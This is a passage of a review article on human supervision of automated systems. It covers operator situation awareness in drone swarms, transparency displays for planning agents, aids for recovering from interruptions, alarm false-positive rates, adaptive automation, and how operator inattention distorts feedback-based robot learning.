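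Fewer interventions might mean that the plans needed less correction, or that people had stopped checking them closely. The researchers measured plan quality, workload and bodily signals, but didn't ask operators what the robots were doing or why. When Chen and colleagues removed human checking in a separate test, plan quality fell from 9.8 to 5.9 and the number of completed tasks from 97.6 to 57.4. Checking could also be demanding. In an 11-minute simulation with 40 robots, the operator used the interface 140 times, or about once every five seconds.

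### Measuring what swarm operators know

*A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction* (Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for including operator awareness in swarm experiments. Researchers first analyze the operator's goals and decisions to list what the operator needs to know. They use that list to design the interface and write SAGAT questions, then test people's awareness and performance together.

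In one study, 31 people used a tablet to help 20 simulated robots search for a target. The operators got messages about hazards that the robots couldn't detect, and could mark these areas on a map or swipe to push nearby robots away. In the three versions of the task, the hazards appeared at scattered points, moved, or spread. Each person did each version twice, for five minutes each time. The experimenters paused every task twice to ask 14 SAGAT questions, and people rated their own awareness with SART afterward.

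In the second round, people with higher SAGAT scores finished with their robots closer to the target, with a correlation of −0.61 between score and distance. Perception and projection scores each correlated with distance at about −0.6, and comprehension scores at only −0.32. The overall link is much stronger than the 0.26 average across other settings, but with 31 people, its true size could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.8. The researchers also concentrated on the second round partly because it had more significant correlations, which tends to exaggerate effects, as does the filtering that Bakdash and colleagues criticized. Success may also have made the questions easier, since robots gathered at the target are easier to locate than scattered ones.

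The self-ratings had no significant correlation with performance. They correlated with SAGAT scores at −0.51, which Wattearachchi and colleagues interpret as agreement between the two measures. If the sign is right, the measures disagree, because people with higher SAGAT scores tended to rate their own awareness lower. The claim that the interface was easy to learn also has mixed support. Between rounds, performance improved with scattered hazards, got worse with moving ones and didn't change significantly with spreading ones.

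*FleetScape* (2026) used SAGAT to test a mixed-reality sand table with pilots who supervised drone fleets of three sizes. Their average self-rated mental load rose from 4.17 to 5.83 and then 6.33 as the fleet grew. Their awareness of the mission's progress showed no consistent trend, as the effect of fleet size differed between perception, comprehension and projection.

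## Displays that show what a machine is doing, why, and what comes next

Swarm displays mostly show where robots are and how the group is moving. If software also plans what the robots should do, the operator has to decide whether to accept the plan, and a map of positions doesn't show the reasons for it. Human-factors researchers call a display transparent to the degree that it shows what a machine is doing, why, and what results it predicts.

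### What to show about a plan

*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) presents a prominent transparency model from the US Army Research Laboratory. The model adapts Endsley's three levels of awareness to describe what a display should reveal. Level 1 covers the machine's current state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and how uncertain they are.

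Suppose the twelve search drones from earlier sections fly at 10 meters per second, the valley beyond the ridge takes 14 minutes to search, and the planning software proposes to send drone 7.

| Level | What the screen shows | What the operator can judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Actions and plans | A dashed line from drone 7 to the valley, 2.4 km away, and the position of every drone | Whether the plan serves the goal |
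| 2. Reasons | Drone 4 is only 1.2 km away but has 12 minutes of battery and would need 18. Drone 7 has 25 minutes and would need 22. | Whether the planner used the right facts |
| 3. Expected results | The search ends in 18 minutes. Drone 7 lands with about 3 minutes of battery left, or 0 to 5 depending on the wind. | Whether the result is worth the risk |

With only the first level, the plan looks like a mistake, because drone 4 is closer. The second level explains the choice and can also expose an error. An operator who knows that drone 4's battery was just changed can see that the planner is using an old battery reading.

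Chen and colleagues suggest ways to show such facts without long lists of numbers. A planner could enlarge the icons of vehicles that would arrive soonest, fade those that lack the right equipment, and draw a wide band around an uncertain path. They found less agreement about how to show probabilities. For example, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 looks slight, but expressed as odds it is a rise from 19:1 to 99:1.

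A display doesn't always need all three levels. An operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and its likely result. A display that reveals an unreliable planner ought to lower people's trust in the machine, so greater trust isn't the aim. Chen and colleagues also warned that the extra information might increase workload, and called for experiments to test this.

### Judging a recommended plan

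Mercado and colleagues tested the model on people directing a mixed group of unmanned vehicles (*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, 2016). For each mission, a software agent recommended a first-choice plan and a backup. Each participant worked with three levels of transparency. The agent's first choice was wrong in three of every eight missions, so a participant who always accepted it would have been right 62.5% of the time.

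Greater transparency helped people use the agent's advice more accurately, according to the summary of *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024). They also trusted the agent more, without taking longer to decide or rating their workload higher.

Accuracy can improve because people accept more good advice or reject more bad advice. The 2024 article reports an experiment that separated these effects. In each of 200 missions, 131 students chose between two vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery. A program recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the display showed only how much weight the program gave each factor. In the other half, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, the program had allowed for and how they changed each vehicle's scores.

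When the advice was wrong, the fuller display contained the evidence: either the program's calculation left out a relevant condition, or it used the wrong value for a condition's effect. Yet students with the fuller display rejected no more of the wrong advice. They accepted more of the correct advice, decided faster, rated their workload lower and trusted the program more.

Suppose that in 100 missions, 75 recommendations are right and 25 are wrong. With the simpler display, people accept 80% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, so they choose correctly 75 times (60 right recommendations accepted and 15 wrong ones rejected). With the fuller display, they accept 88% of the right ones and still 40% of the wrong ones, so they choose correctly 81 times (66 + 15). Accuracy improves, but they follow bad advice ten times with either display. The improvement would be worth little if rejecting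 a good plan only delays the mission by a few minutes while accepting a bad one means losing a vehicle.

The experiment also found that the fuller display made people more biased toward agreeing, which sounds worse than it is. It used two standard measures of judgment. If H is the share of right advice that people accept and F is the share of wrong advice that they accept, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

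c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means that people are better at telling right advice from wrong, and a lower c means a stronger tendency to agree. In the example, d′ rises from 1.09 to 1.43 and c falls from −0.29 to −0.46. If F stays the same, any rise in H must change both measures in this way, so the added bias need not mean that people became gullible. The real disappointment is that F didn't fall.

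Other experiments summarized in the article suggest why. In one, transparency helped people reject wrong advice from a program they already knew to be less reliable, but not from one they already knew to be highly reliable. When they expected the advice to be right, they may have become complacent and not looked closely at the explanation. In another experiment, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

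Showing students how confident the program was, an obvious remedy, had no overall benefit because they turned down good advice along with the bad. About half of the 131 students also saw whether the program was "highly" confident (right 90% of the time) or "somewhat" confident (60%). They accepted less advice when the program was only somewhat confident, but they did not make better use of the explanation.

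### When more explanation makes people defer

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reports two experiments on the complacency that such displays are supposed to prevent. Participants supervised a simulated convoy of three vehicles while watching for targets. A software agent called RoboLeader suggested route changes, some of them wrong. Different groups saw different amounts of its reasoning. The researchers judged complacency mainly by how often participants accepted a wrong suggestion.

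In the first experiment, people had information only about the route they were on. Access to RoboLeader's reasoning made them less complacent. But when the researchers added further information that was ambiguous, people became more complacent again and performed worse, and their trust matched the agent's reliability less well.

Information is ambiguous if the operator can't tell what it implies. An hour-old report of fog, for instance, could mean that the road is still dangerous or that the fog has probably cleared. An operator who can't tell which may leave the decision to the agent. If so, an operator who accepts a wrong suggestion may still have checked it.

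In the second experiment, people had information about both the current route and the suggested one. RoboLeader's reasoning had little effect on complacency, perhaps because people could compare the routes themselves. Differences between individuals mattered more. An explanation should help most when it gives operators facts they need and can't easily get elsewhere.

### Why the reviews disagree

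A systematic review of 17 controlled experiments found that transparency tended to improve people's awareness and performance, without adding workload, when they responded to a machine's proposals or supervised it. But the results varied with the task, the kind of machine and how well designers had built the information into the main display.

Rajabiyazdi's team was more cautious in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*. They combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. The two results are compatible, because most results can point the same way even when the average effect is too small or too variable to distinguish from zero. Ten studies is also a small sample, especially when each used a different display. Experiments based on the Army model have produced conflicting results about its third level. Adding information about uncertainty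 raised usability ratings in one study and lowered them in another.

Most of this research tested students or other novices on simplified tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The first two made small automatic devices visible, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions, and the crews performed better. The benefit did not appear in the third, where automation carried out whole procedures and separate displays showed what it was doing.

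Bainbridge's point that automatic controllers can camouflage a developing fault may explain the first two results. A display that shows how hard a controller is working reveals information that the automation had hidden. The crews in the third experiment had to follow a larger sequence of actions on dedicated screens, which may have drawn their attention away from the plant. But that experiment changed both the kind of automation and how it was displayed, so we can't tell which change removed the benefit.

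### An Army study that may have its result backward

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues reached the most negative conclusion in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (2026). In their study at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, 24 Army aviators did four jobs at once on a computer: answering radio calls, keeping a drifting circle on target, managing fuel and responding to warning lights. The system estimated their workload from the state of the tasks. When the estimate rose too high, the system either offered to take over a job or took it without asking. It gave jobs back in the same way when the estimate fell too low.

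The opaque display showed only switches that turned the automation of each job on and off. The transparent display added a panel with the estimated workload and the limits that triggered a change, and it let the aviator adjust some of the system's rules. Each aviator spent ten minutes with each combination of display and method of transfer.

The report says that the transparent display significantly increased workload, measured by a composite of ten indicators (p = .002), and that it made multitasking and monitoring worse. It also says that the opaque display led to better comprehension and projection. Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend opaque displays by default in demanding flight. Their own averages give a different picture:

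| Average for both methods of transfer | Opaque display | Transparent display |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.4 | 61.0 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| Score for responding to lights | 65.2 | 67.5 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.29 | 0.63 |

Self-rated workload hardly differed between the transparent and opaque displays (p = .765). Of the ten workload indicators, only multitasking efficiency and the score for the lights differed significantly. Both were better with the transparent display, and projection was much better with it. According to the report, only comprehension was better with the opaque display.

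The researchers most likely mixed up the signs. They reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers would mean higher workload, and reported multitasking efficiency as −0.63 and −0.80. They seem to have later read the higher number, −0.63, as the better performance. The table could instead be mislabeled, but swapping the two displays' labels would correct the projection result and make the comprehension result wrong. Until the researchers resolve this, the study is weak evidence that transparency raises workload and does not justify hiding information from pilots.

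The finding about transfers of control is more consistent. Comprehension averaged 0.84 when aviators decided whether to hand over a job and 0.64 when the system decided. Part of that gap may exist because one question was about which jobs had been automated during the previous round, and a person who pressed the switch is likely to remember.

Several differences between these studies probably matter more than the amount of information on the screen. Mercado's participants and the 131 students judged a specific recommendation, with an explanation that bore directly on it. The Army panel showed when the automation would step in, which didn't help the aviators answer a radio call. The students also had time to read the explanation because they had only one task, while the aviators had four. Finally, the studies measured success differently. A display can help people accept good advice quickly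 without making them better at catching bad advice, so an average over both depends on how often the machine is wrong.

### Showing drivers what the car has missed

A driver in a partially automated car doesn't have time to study an explanation, and during a silent failure the car doesn't detect any problem to explain. A continuous display could still help the drivers who see a hazard but expect the car to deal with it. If the car always marks the objects it has detected, an unmarked pedestrian is a sign that it won't brake.

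*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea in a moving simulator with 48 drivers in four equal groups. One group saw no extra information, one saw colored boxes around everything the car had detected, one saw a green line showing the car's planned path for the next 3 to 5 seconds, and one saw both the boxes and the line. Half of each group drove by day and half by night.

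Every driver faced six silent failures, in which the car issued no takeover request. In one, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked car. In another, the car approached roadworks that had been in view for some time. Depending on the display, the box around the hazard was missing, the green line ran straight through the hazard, or both.

Drivers took over in about 85% of the events analyzed, and the type of display made no significant difference to their success. Conditions on the road mattered much more. Drivers had about 1.1 seconds more to spare when the hazard was visible from the start than when it was hidden at first, and 0.6 seconds less at night than by day.

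The displays did change how drivers felt. Drivers who saw the boxes rated their awareness about 0.6 points higher than those with no display, on a scale that went up to 7. Those who saw both the boxes and the line rated it lower than those who saw only the boxes, perhaps because the view was too cluttered. The green line mainly raised trust, which is a doubtful benefit when the car is about to hit something. Trust rose by about 16 points with the line alone and 21 with the line and boxes together, on a scale where answers ranged from 0 to 91.

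Wang and colleagues argue that the displays improved takeovers indirectly, by improving awareness. For the boxes, their statistical model multiplies the link from display to awareness (0.84) by the link from awareness to success (0.51), for an indirect effect of about 0.43. The indirect effect was significant for all three displays.

But drivers rated their own awareness after each event, and the researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence these ratings. Drivers may therefore have rated their awareness higher because they succeeded, rather than succeeding because they were more aware. The article also contradicts itself about driving at night, when drivers supposedly became more vigilant. Its discussion says they rated their awareness higher at night, but its results show they rated it lower.

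With only twelve drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Drivers were also unusually likely to expect failures, since they practiced one beforehand and then met six in a single drive. A better test would give drivers hours of faultless automation before the first failure and compare how many avoid it with each display.

### Using touch instead of sight

Any visual display competes with whatever else the person is looking at, a problem that vibration avoids. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people watched autonomous ground and aerial vehicles for hazards. Vibration, alone or combined with visual cues, led to higher self-rated awareness than visual cues alone, with no increase in workload.

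The study measured awareness with SART, a questionnaire that partly covers the demands on people's attention. It also found that workload rose and fell with the demands of the situation, but this finding is less informative because SART and the workload questionnaire cover much the same thing.

*Buzz Buzz*, a doctoral thesis at Rice University (Pandey, 2021), used objective questions. Students sat in a mock-up of a self-driving (Level 4) car and played the game Fruit Ninja on a phone while a recorded drive ran on the screen in front of them. Half of them wore an armband with two small vibrating devices. About 25 seconds before the car reached an accident, traffic jam, roadworks, animal or closed road, the armband vibrated in a pattern specific to that event. The patterns were meant to inform the students without interrupting their game, so they were not takeover requests.

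Among 134 students, those with the armband correctly identified an average of 4.33 of the five events, compared with 3.25 for those without it. They also looked up at the road less often and played the game about equally well. When Pandey asked what was on the road ahead, the armband clearly helped with accidents and traffic jams but made no difference for closed roads.

Much of the advantage may come from remembering what each vibration meant. Pandey spent ten minutes teaching the armband group the five patterns, then tested them. During the drive, the screen went blank about five seconds after the vibration and 20 seconds before the event. A participant who remembered the pattern could therefore answer "roadworks" without having seen any. In an earlier test, 14 students using the same type of device recognized these five patterns 86% of the time. At that rate, recognition alone would produce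 about 4.3 correct answers out of five, almost exactly what the armband group achieved.

Knowing that there are roadworks ahead is still useful, and 25 seconds of warning is far more than the seven seconds typical of takeover experiments. But the driver doesn't learn which lane is closed or whether a truck is alongside, and looking up less often makes it harder to find out. Nobody in the experiment had to take control, so it is unknown whether the early warning would have made a takeover faster or safer. The cues also can't warn a driver about a hazard that the car has neither detected nor received a report of.

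## Catching up after an interruption, and staying involved between interruptions

An operator returning to a busy display may have many changes to catch up on at once. If the person supervising the twelve search drones turns away for two minutes to brief a rescue crew, they then have to find out what changed, which changes still matter and which one needs action first. Drone 3 may have lost its radio link and regained it, which needs no action. Drone 9 may have gone home with a low battery, which leaves part of the valley unsearched until another drone takes its place.

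Shift workers usually get help catching up. The *Human-system Interface Style Guide for ACORN Control System* (2026) describes how particle accelerator operators do this after about 16 hours away. Their crew chief briefs them, the previous shift gives them a detailed account of what happened and what needs attention, and an electronic log records almost every action anyone took. They also learn what to ignore, such as an alarm that someone outside the control room is already dealing with. An operator who was away for two minutes has similar questions but rarely gets a briefing.

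### Why changes go unnoticed

Change blindness is the failure to notice a visible change. A change normally attracts the eye because something flickers or jumps. An operator who is looking elsewhere at that moment misses the movement and has to compare the display with a memory of how it looked before. People remember few details of an earlier display. On a map of moving aircraft or drones, the operator also has to work out which symbol is which.

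St. John and Smallman (2006), in *Getting Back Up to Speed*, divide recovery from an interruption into four stages: preparing for it, recalling what one was doing, detecting what changed, and working out what the changes mean and how to respond. Much of the earlier research dealt with recall, which matters most in tasks that don't change while the person is away. Drones keep flying, so a note such as "send drone 9 north next" may be out of date by the time the operator reads it.

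### Replay or a list of changes

A supervisor could catch up after an interruption by watching a fast replay of the missed period. *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task* (St. John, Smallman and Manes, 2005) compared replay with other aids. Thirty-five people watched about 50 aircraft on a simulated naval map and reported significant changes, such as an unidentified aircraft turning toward their ship. Each person used one of five versions of the display for three 15-minute scenarios. The screen went blank five times per scenario, for 30 seconds or two minutes, while the aircraft kept moving.

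| Aid | How it worked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | Current map only | 17 s to report a change seen live, 23 s after an interruption |
| Replay | Missed period at 20 times normal speed | 22 s live, 32 s after an interruption |
| Replay with markers | Red triangles on changed aircraft, during the replay only | Fewer misses than plain replay |
| Markers | Triangles that stayed until the person reported the change | Few misses, but the most errors |
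| Change log | A table of changes, linked to the aircraft on the map | 1 s live, 10 s after an interruption, no misses and the fewest errors |

These times cover only correct reports and leave out the time the screen was blank. People without an aid missed 30% of changes during live monitoring and up to 48% of those that happened during interruptions.

Replay failed because people still had to spot the changes themselves. It compressed a two-minute gap into six seconds, in which five or six changes went by among dozens of moving symbols. Watching it also took attention away from the live situation, which effectively lengthened the interruption. People still used it about 30 times per scenario, with no decline from the first scenario to the last. The permanent markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed.

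The change log had a large advantage in this test because it listed the changes that people had to report, so they could find the answers in the table without judging which changes were significant. The experiment shows that a good log solves the problem of detecting changes, but it provides little evidence of whether people then understand them.

### When the log is one more thing to watch

Operators usually have other work to do as well. In *Supporting dynamic change detection*, Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016) built the same kind of log into a simulation. In it, 51 students classified aircraft by threat, judged how urgent each threat was and fired at hostile ones. Some aircraft turned hostile partway through, and students had to notice this to protect their ship.

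The log didn't help. Students with it missed 14.9% of the critical changes and those without it missed 13.2%, not a statistically significant difference. Students with the log rated their mental load higher (7.2 against 6.3 out of 10), and hostile aircraft hit their ship more often. They also more often looked at an aircraft that had changed, or at its entry in the log, without noticing the change. When the researchers removed the other tasks and tested 39 new students, the log worked well again. With it, students missed fewer changes, found them faster and reported less load.

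The log's contents probably contributed to the first result. It recorded every change in chronological order, and only 8 of the 33 changes in each four-minute scenario were critical. Students who were already busy had to search a mostly irrelevant list, and they spent only about 2% of their time looking at it. Neither experiment included interruptions, so the results are better evidence about continuous monitoring than about catching up.

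A display could present messages differently just after an interruption than during normal monitoring. St. John and Smallman found that people supervising a mission did better when new messages appeared directly on the map than when they had to open each one. They suggest the extra clutter may be worthwhile just after an interruption, when catching up is the operator's main job, but not during normal monitoring.

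### A timeline for drone operators

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues at MIT tried to make replay more useful by letting operators jump to particular events. They put icons on a timeline to mark events such as a new threat or a drone changing its route. Clicking an icon showed the map as it had been at that moment. A second version could also play a chosen period at about ten times normal speed.

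Nine students supervised four simulated drones, some with one of these aids and some with neither. Each left the room six times for about two minutes. Students with an aid reported 90% of the events they had missed, compared with 75% for those without. Recovery times didn't differ significantly. Scott and colleagues also describe decisions after simple changes as significantly more accurate with the aids, but the p-value was 0.102, just above their lenient threshold of 0.1.

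The aids seemed most useful when the current map was misleading. In one case, a threat had appeared on a drone's route and was drifting south. A student who saw only where the threat was now might send the drone around either side, but the threat's earlier positions showed that north was safer.

*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Mission Control Operations* (Wan, Scott and Cummings, 2007) then tested a timeline for a commander who supervised a team of drone operators protecting a convoy. Twelve people took part, five of them with military experience. The interruptions lasted one minute, and recovery time was the time between the person's return and their first action.

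| Average recovery time | With timeline | Without timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Military, simple decision | 14.0 s | 23.3 s |
| Military, complex decision | 36.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Non-military, simple decision | 9.3 s | 11.3 s |
| Non-military, complex decision | 17.3 s | 16.0 s |

After the complex event, three of six people with the timeline made the best decision, compared with one of six without it. That difference might justify a slower response in some jobs, but the commander had only about 20 seconds to deal with this event, so an average of 36 seconds was too slow. Each average for people with military experience comes from only two or three people, which is too few to show whether the timeline slowed them.

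Results improved in a later experiment. *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks* (Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings, 2014) reports that people recovered both faster and more accurately with a timeline. Among 24 participants, recovery took about 10 seconds on average with the timeline and 28 without it. These interruptions lasted two minutes, which made it harder to rely on memory. After a very short interruption, reading a timeline may take longer than looking at the map, so a timeline is probably most useful after longer absences.

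### Summaries written by language models

A language model could turn a long log into a few sentences about what happened and what needs attention. The closest evidence on how well this works comes from hospitals and software development. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites evaluations in which clinicians reviewed model-written summaries for patient handovers and found omissions and mischaracterizations that a person had to correct.

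A doctor going off duty can correct such a summary because they know the patient. If drones have been flying unwatched, nobody knows what happened, so the returning operator can't tell what the summary leaves out. A safer design would use fixed rules to list critical events, such as a lost link, and let the model describe only the rest. Each sentence of the summary could also link to the entries it came from, as the rows of the change log linked to aircraft on the map.

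Software developers who run several AI coding agents at once have a similar problem. In interviews for *ParallelPilot* (2026), 14 of them described missing the moment when an agent stalled or needed input, and losing track of which session was working on which feature. People who tried a tool designed to help said they were more aware, recovered context more easily, and were comfortable supervising more sessions, but they did not necessarily feel more confident about checking the agents' work. These are self-ratings. A stronger test would ask developers what each agent had changed and compare their answers with the record.

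### When most alarms are false

All these aids assume that the operator has come back to the display. An alarm can bring the operator back, but if real faults are rare, even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms. Let p be the share of checks on which there is a fault, h the share of faults that trigger the alarm, and f the share of normal checks that also trigger it. The probability that an alarm is real is

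hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose the detector catches 99% of faults and gives a false alarm on 1% of normal checks.

| How often a check finds a real fault | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row, so when drones are more reliable, each alarm is less likely to indicate a real fault. Operators may then start to ignore alarms, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect.

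False alarms take more of the operator's time as the group grows. If the software checks each of the twelve drones once a minute and one check in 1,000 finds a fault, the operator gets about seven false alarms an hour and a real one roughly every 84 minutes. At 20 seconds each, the false alarms take 4% of the operator's time, which seems worthwhile to avoid missing a fault. With 100 drones, 60 false alarms an hour would take a third of the operator's time.

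A designer can make the detector less sensitive. If it then catches only 80% of faults but gives a false alarm on just 0.05% of normal checks, 62% of alarms are real, and the operator of 100 drones gets only three false ones an hour. But the detector also misses about 1.2 faults an hour, up from 0.06. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm a missed fault does and how often people would have ignored the more sensitive alarm.

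Alarms also differ in urgency. *Counting the Wait* (2026) summarizes research showing that interruptions are less disruptive when they come at a natural break in a task. A warning that a drone's battery has ten minutes left could wait until the operator finishes a command, but a warning that the drone is about to hit a hill has to appear immediately. Software can rank the less urgent warnings in a queue. In an earlier experiment that St. John and Smallman describe, people found the most significant changes faster in a log sorted by importance than with other displays. They took 29% longer when the display circled the changed aircraft on the map. But if the software underrates an event, the event will be near the bottom of the list, where a busy operator is least likely to look.

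### A scheduling aid that created more work

A planning aid can direct attention to problems that haven't happened yet. In the experiment that measured waiting times with four armed drones, the operators who got warnings of busy periods and suggestions for rescheduling did worst. Cummings and Mitchell explain how this happened in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*.

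The aid highlighted times when several aircraft would need attention at once, dimmed the rest of the schedule and suggested moving a particular deadline. Each suggestion resolved one conflict but could create another later. Operators could ask headquarters for a delay, and were almost certain to get it if they asked at least 15 minutes ahead. But predictions that far ahead were much less reliable than those for the next five minutes, and the display highlighted both in the same way. Under pressure, operators treated the predicted conflicts as equally likely.

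In the 30-minute session with more unexpected events, these operators asked for an average of 27 delays, nearly one a minute, compared with five for those who had only a table of the schedule. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, attribute this preoccupation with the schedule to the way the display showed the computer's predictions. In the quieter session, the aid did no significant harm, because operators had time both to replan and to watch the aircraft.

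The version that armed and fired weapons automatically unless the operator objected did best on several measures, because it removed work instead of suggesting more. But its operators let it destroy more wrong targets than operators using either timeline version did, though the experiment was small and this difference was not statistically significant.

Two operators became overloaded. One concentrated on two aircraft at a time and missed three targets. The other tried to manage all four, missed six targets and left one aircraft circling for nearly five minutes. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that an aid should help a busy operator decide what to leave alone. It could show only the next few minutes in detail and indicate how uncertain any conflicts further ahead are.

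### Leaving the operator part of the job

Operators would have less to catch up on if they stayed involved between interruptions. Intermediate automation, in which the machine does only part of each task, can keep them involved. The search software might propose three routes and let the operator choose one, or the operator might draw the route and let the drone fly it.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* found that the effects of such arrangements varied widely in the box-clearing experiment described earlier. When the person and computer generated options together, performance was significantly worse than when either did so alone, probably because people took time to compare the computer's ideas with their own. When the computer selected among the options, people had a lower workload and higher awareness, but performance improved only slightly.

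The help that worked best in routine operation also left people least ready for a failure. Keeping them ready would have slowed routine work. The slowdown may be reasonable if failures are common or severe, but it is harder to justify if the system almost never fails.

### Taking the job back for ten minutes

Another approach is to automate the job fully but return it to the person now and then. In 1996 Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tested this in a flight simulation much like the one in the complacency experiments. People did three 30-minute sessions with automation monitoring the gauges. Midway through the second session, one group took over the gauges for ten minutes. People in another group took over only if they had been missing too many automation failures. For everyone else, the gauges stayed automated throughout.

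All the groups were poor at detecting failures for the first 40 minutes. Two groups then had ten minutes of manual control, a ninth of the total time, and both detected significantly more failures for the rest of the experiment.

The benefit could have come from practice at reading the gauges, or just from a reminder to watch them. If a reminder is enough, a simpler prompt might work as well. The follow-up also lasted only 40 minutes, so the experiment can't show how often an operator would need a turn over months of work.

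Manual turns are harder to arrange with several robots. In the earlier fan-out example, each robot could run alone for 240 seconds and then needed 40 seconds of help. An operator with four robots would spend 160 seconds of each 280-second cycle helping them, which leaves 120 seconds for flying one by hand if the operator takes no rest. A ten-minute turn would leave the other three unattended for far longer than they could run alone, unless a colleague looked after them.

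### Automation that adapts to workload

Adaptive automation, like the system the Army aviators used, takes over tasks when the operator seems overloaded and hands them back when the workload is low. It is meant to prevent overload without leaving operators idle for long.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies that compared adaptive automation with fixed automation or manual control. The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. The last column below converts it into a percentage, assuming scores follow a normal curve.

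| Outcome | g | 95% confidence interval | Share of the comparison group that the average adaptive user would outdo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 69% |
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 64% |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 | 62% |

These gains are useful, though an effect of 0.50 is medium by the usual convention, not large as Johnson calls it. A bigger problem is that the averages mix studies that compared adaptive automation with manual control and studies that compared it with fixed automation, so they can't show how much of the benefit came from adapting and how much from having any automation at all. The safety result also combines awareness scores with responses to failures, and the two don't always improve together.

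The size of the benefit seems to depend on what triggers the change. Johnson found the largest gains when systems responded to the operator's state, such as measured workload, smaller gains when they responded to events, and the smallest and least consistent gains when they responded to the operator performing badly. In some experiments of the last kind, people reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety, perhaps because they felt the system was correcting them. Letting people decide when to hand over a job avoids this, and aviators in the 2026 Army study understood the situation better when they made that decision. But deciding adds to the operator's work, and an overloaded person may not do it.

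Automatic switching can also create work. Suppose an operator's workload is 70 out of 100 when doing a job by hand and 45 when the system does it. If the system takes the job when workload is above 65 and returns it when workload is below 50, taking the job will lower the workload to 45, so the system will return it, which will raise the workload to 70, so the system will take it again. The operator then has to keep checking whether they or the system has the job, which is the mode-awareness problem that pilots have. Setting the lower limit at 40 would stop the cycle, but the operator wouldn't get the job back until their other work eased.

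Loss of manual skill was one of Bainbridge's main concerns, and there is little evidence on whether adaptive automation prevents it. Only two of the 35 studies had people do the task by hand afterward. One found no significant difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation, which had handled the critical parts of the task. A system that takes over whenever work gets difficult may let people practice only the easy parts.

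## How an operator's awareness affects interventions and the feedback robots learn from

Some robots learn from the people who supervise them. The operator may rate what the robot has just done, for example by pressing a "good" or "bad" button, or take the controls and show it what to do instead. An operator who has lost track of the robot can step in too late and can also teach it a wrong lesson that it then keeps applying.

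Suppose one operator supervises two robot arms, A and B, that pack mugs into boxes. Arm A drops a mug while the operator is looking at B. The operator may miss the failure, or notice the broken mug but blame the wrong action or the wrong arm. Even an operator who knows what failed may misjudge the scene and make the wrong correction, such as steering A to fetch another mug while the broken one is still blocking the box.

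When an operator misses a failure, the effect on the robot's learning depends on how the learning program treats the absence of an intervention. Some programs learn nothing from it. Others treat it as a sign that the robot was doing well. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) describes one such method, by Spencer and colleagues. With this kind of program, an operator who isn't looking in effect approves whatever the robot does.

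### Two robots and a late rating

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone published in 2009, is an early method for learning from a person's ratings. The program predicts how the person would rate each action and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. It then adjusts its predictions based on the rating it receives. In its basic form, TAMER considers only the immediate rating, not where an action will lead.

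Ratings arrive late because a person has to see the behavior, judge it and press a button, as *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains. TAMER therefore spreads each rating over the robot's recent actions, in proportion to the probability that the person meant each one. *Deep TAMER* (2017), a later version that uses a deep neural network, tried both a gamma distribution, which peaks about 0.3 seconds before the rating and then falls quickly, and an even spread over the period from 0.28 to 4 seconds before the rating.

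Say that each of arm A's actions takes one second. The arm grips a mug badly, lifts it, carries it and drops it, then starts back for another. The operator hears the crash and presses "bad" a second later. The two methods would divide the blame like this:

| Arm A's action | Time before the rating | Gamma curve | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip (the mistake) | 4 to 3 s | Under 0.1% | 27% |
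| Lift | 3 to 2 s | 0.6% | 27% |
| Carry | 2 to 1 s | 12% | 27% |
| Return | 1 to 0 s | 87% | 19% |

With the gamma curve, the arm mostly learns not to go back for another mug. An attentive operator who saw the bad grip and pressed the button just as it ended would have put 87% of the blame on the grip. The even spread gives the bad grip at least some of the blame, and over many ratings the program could learn that lifting and carrying are harmless, because they also occur in successful runs.

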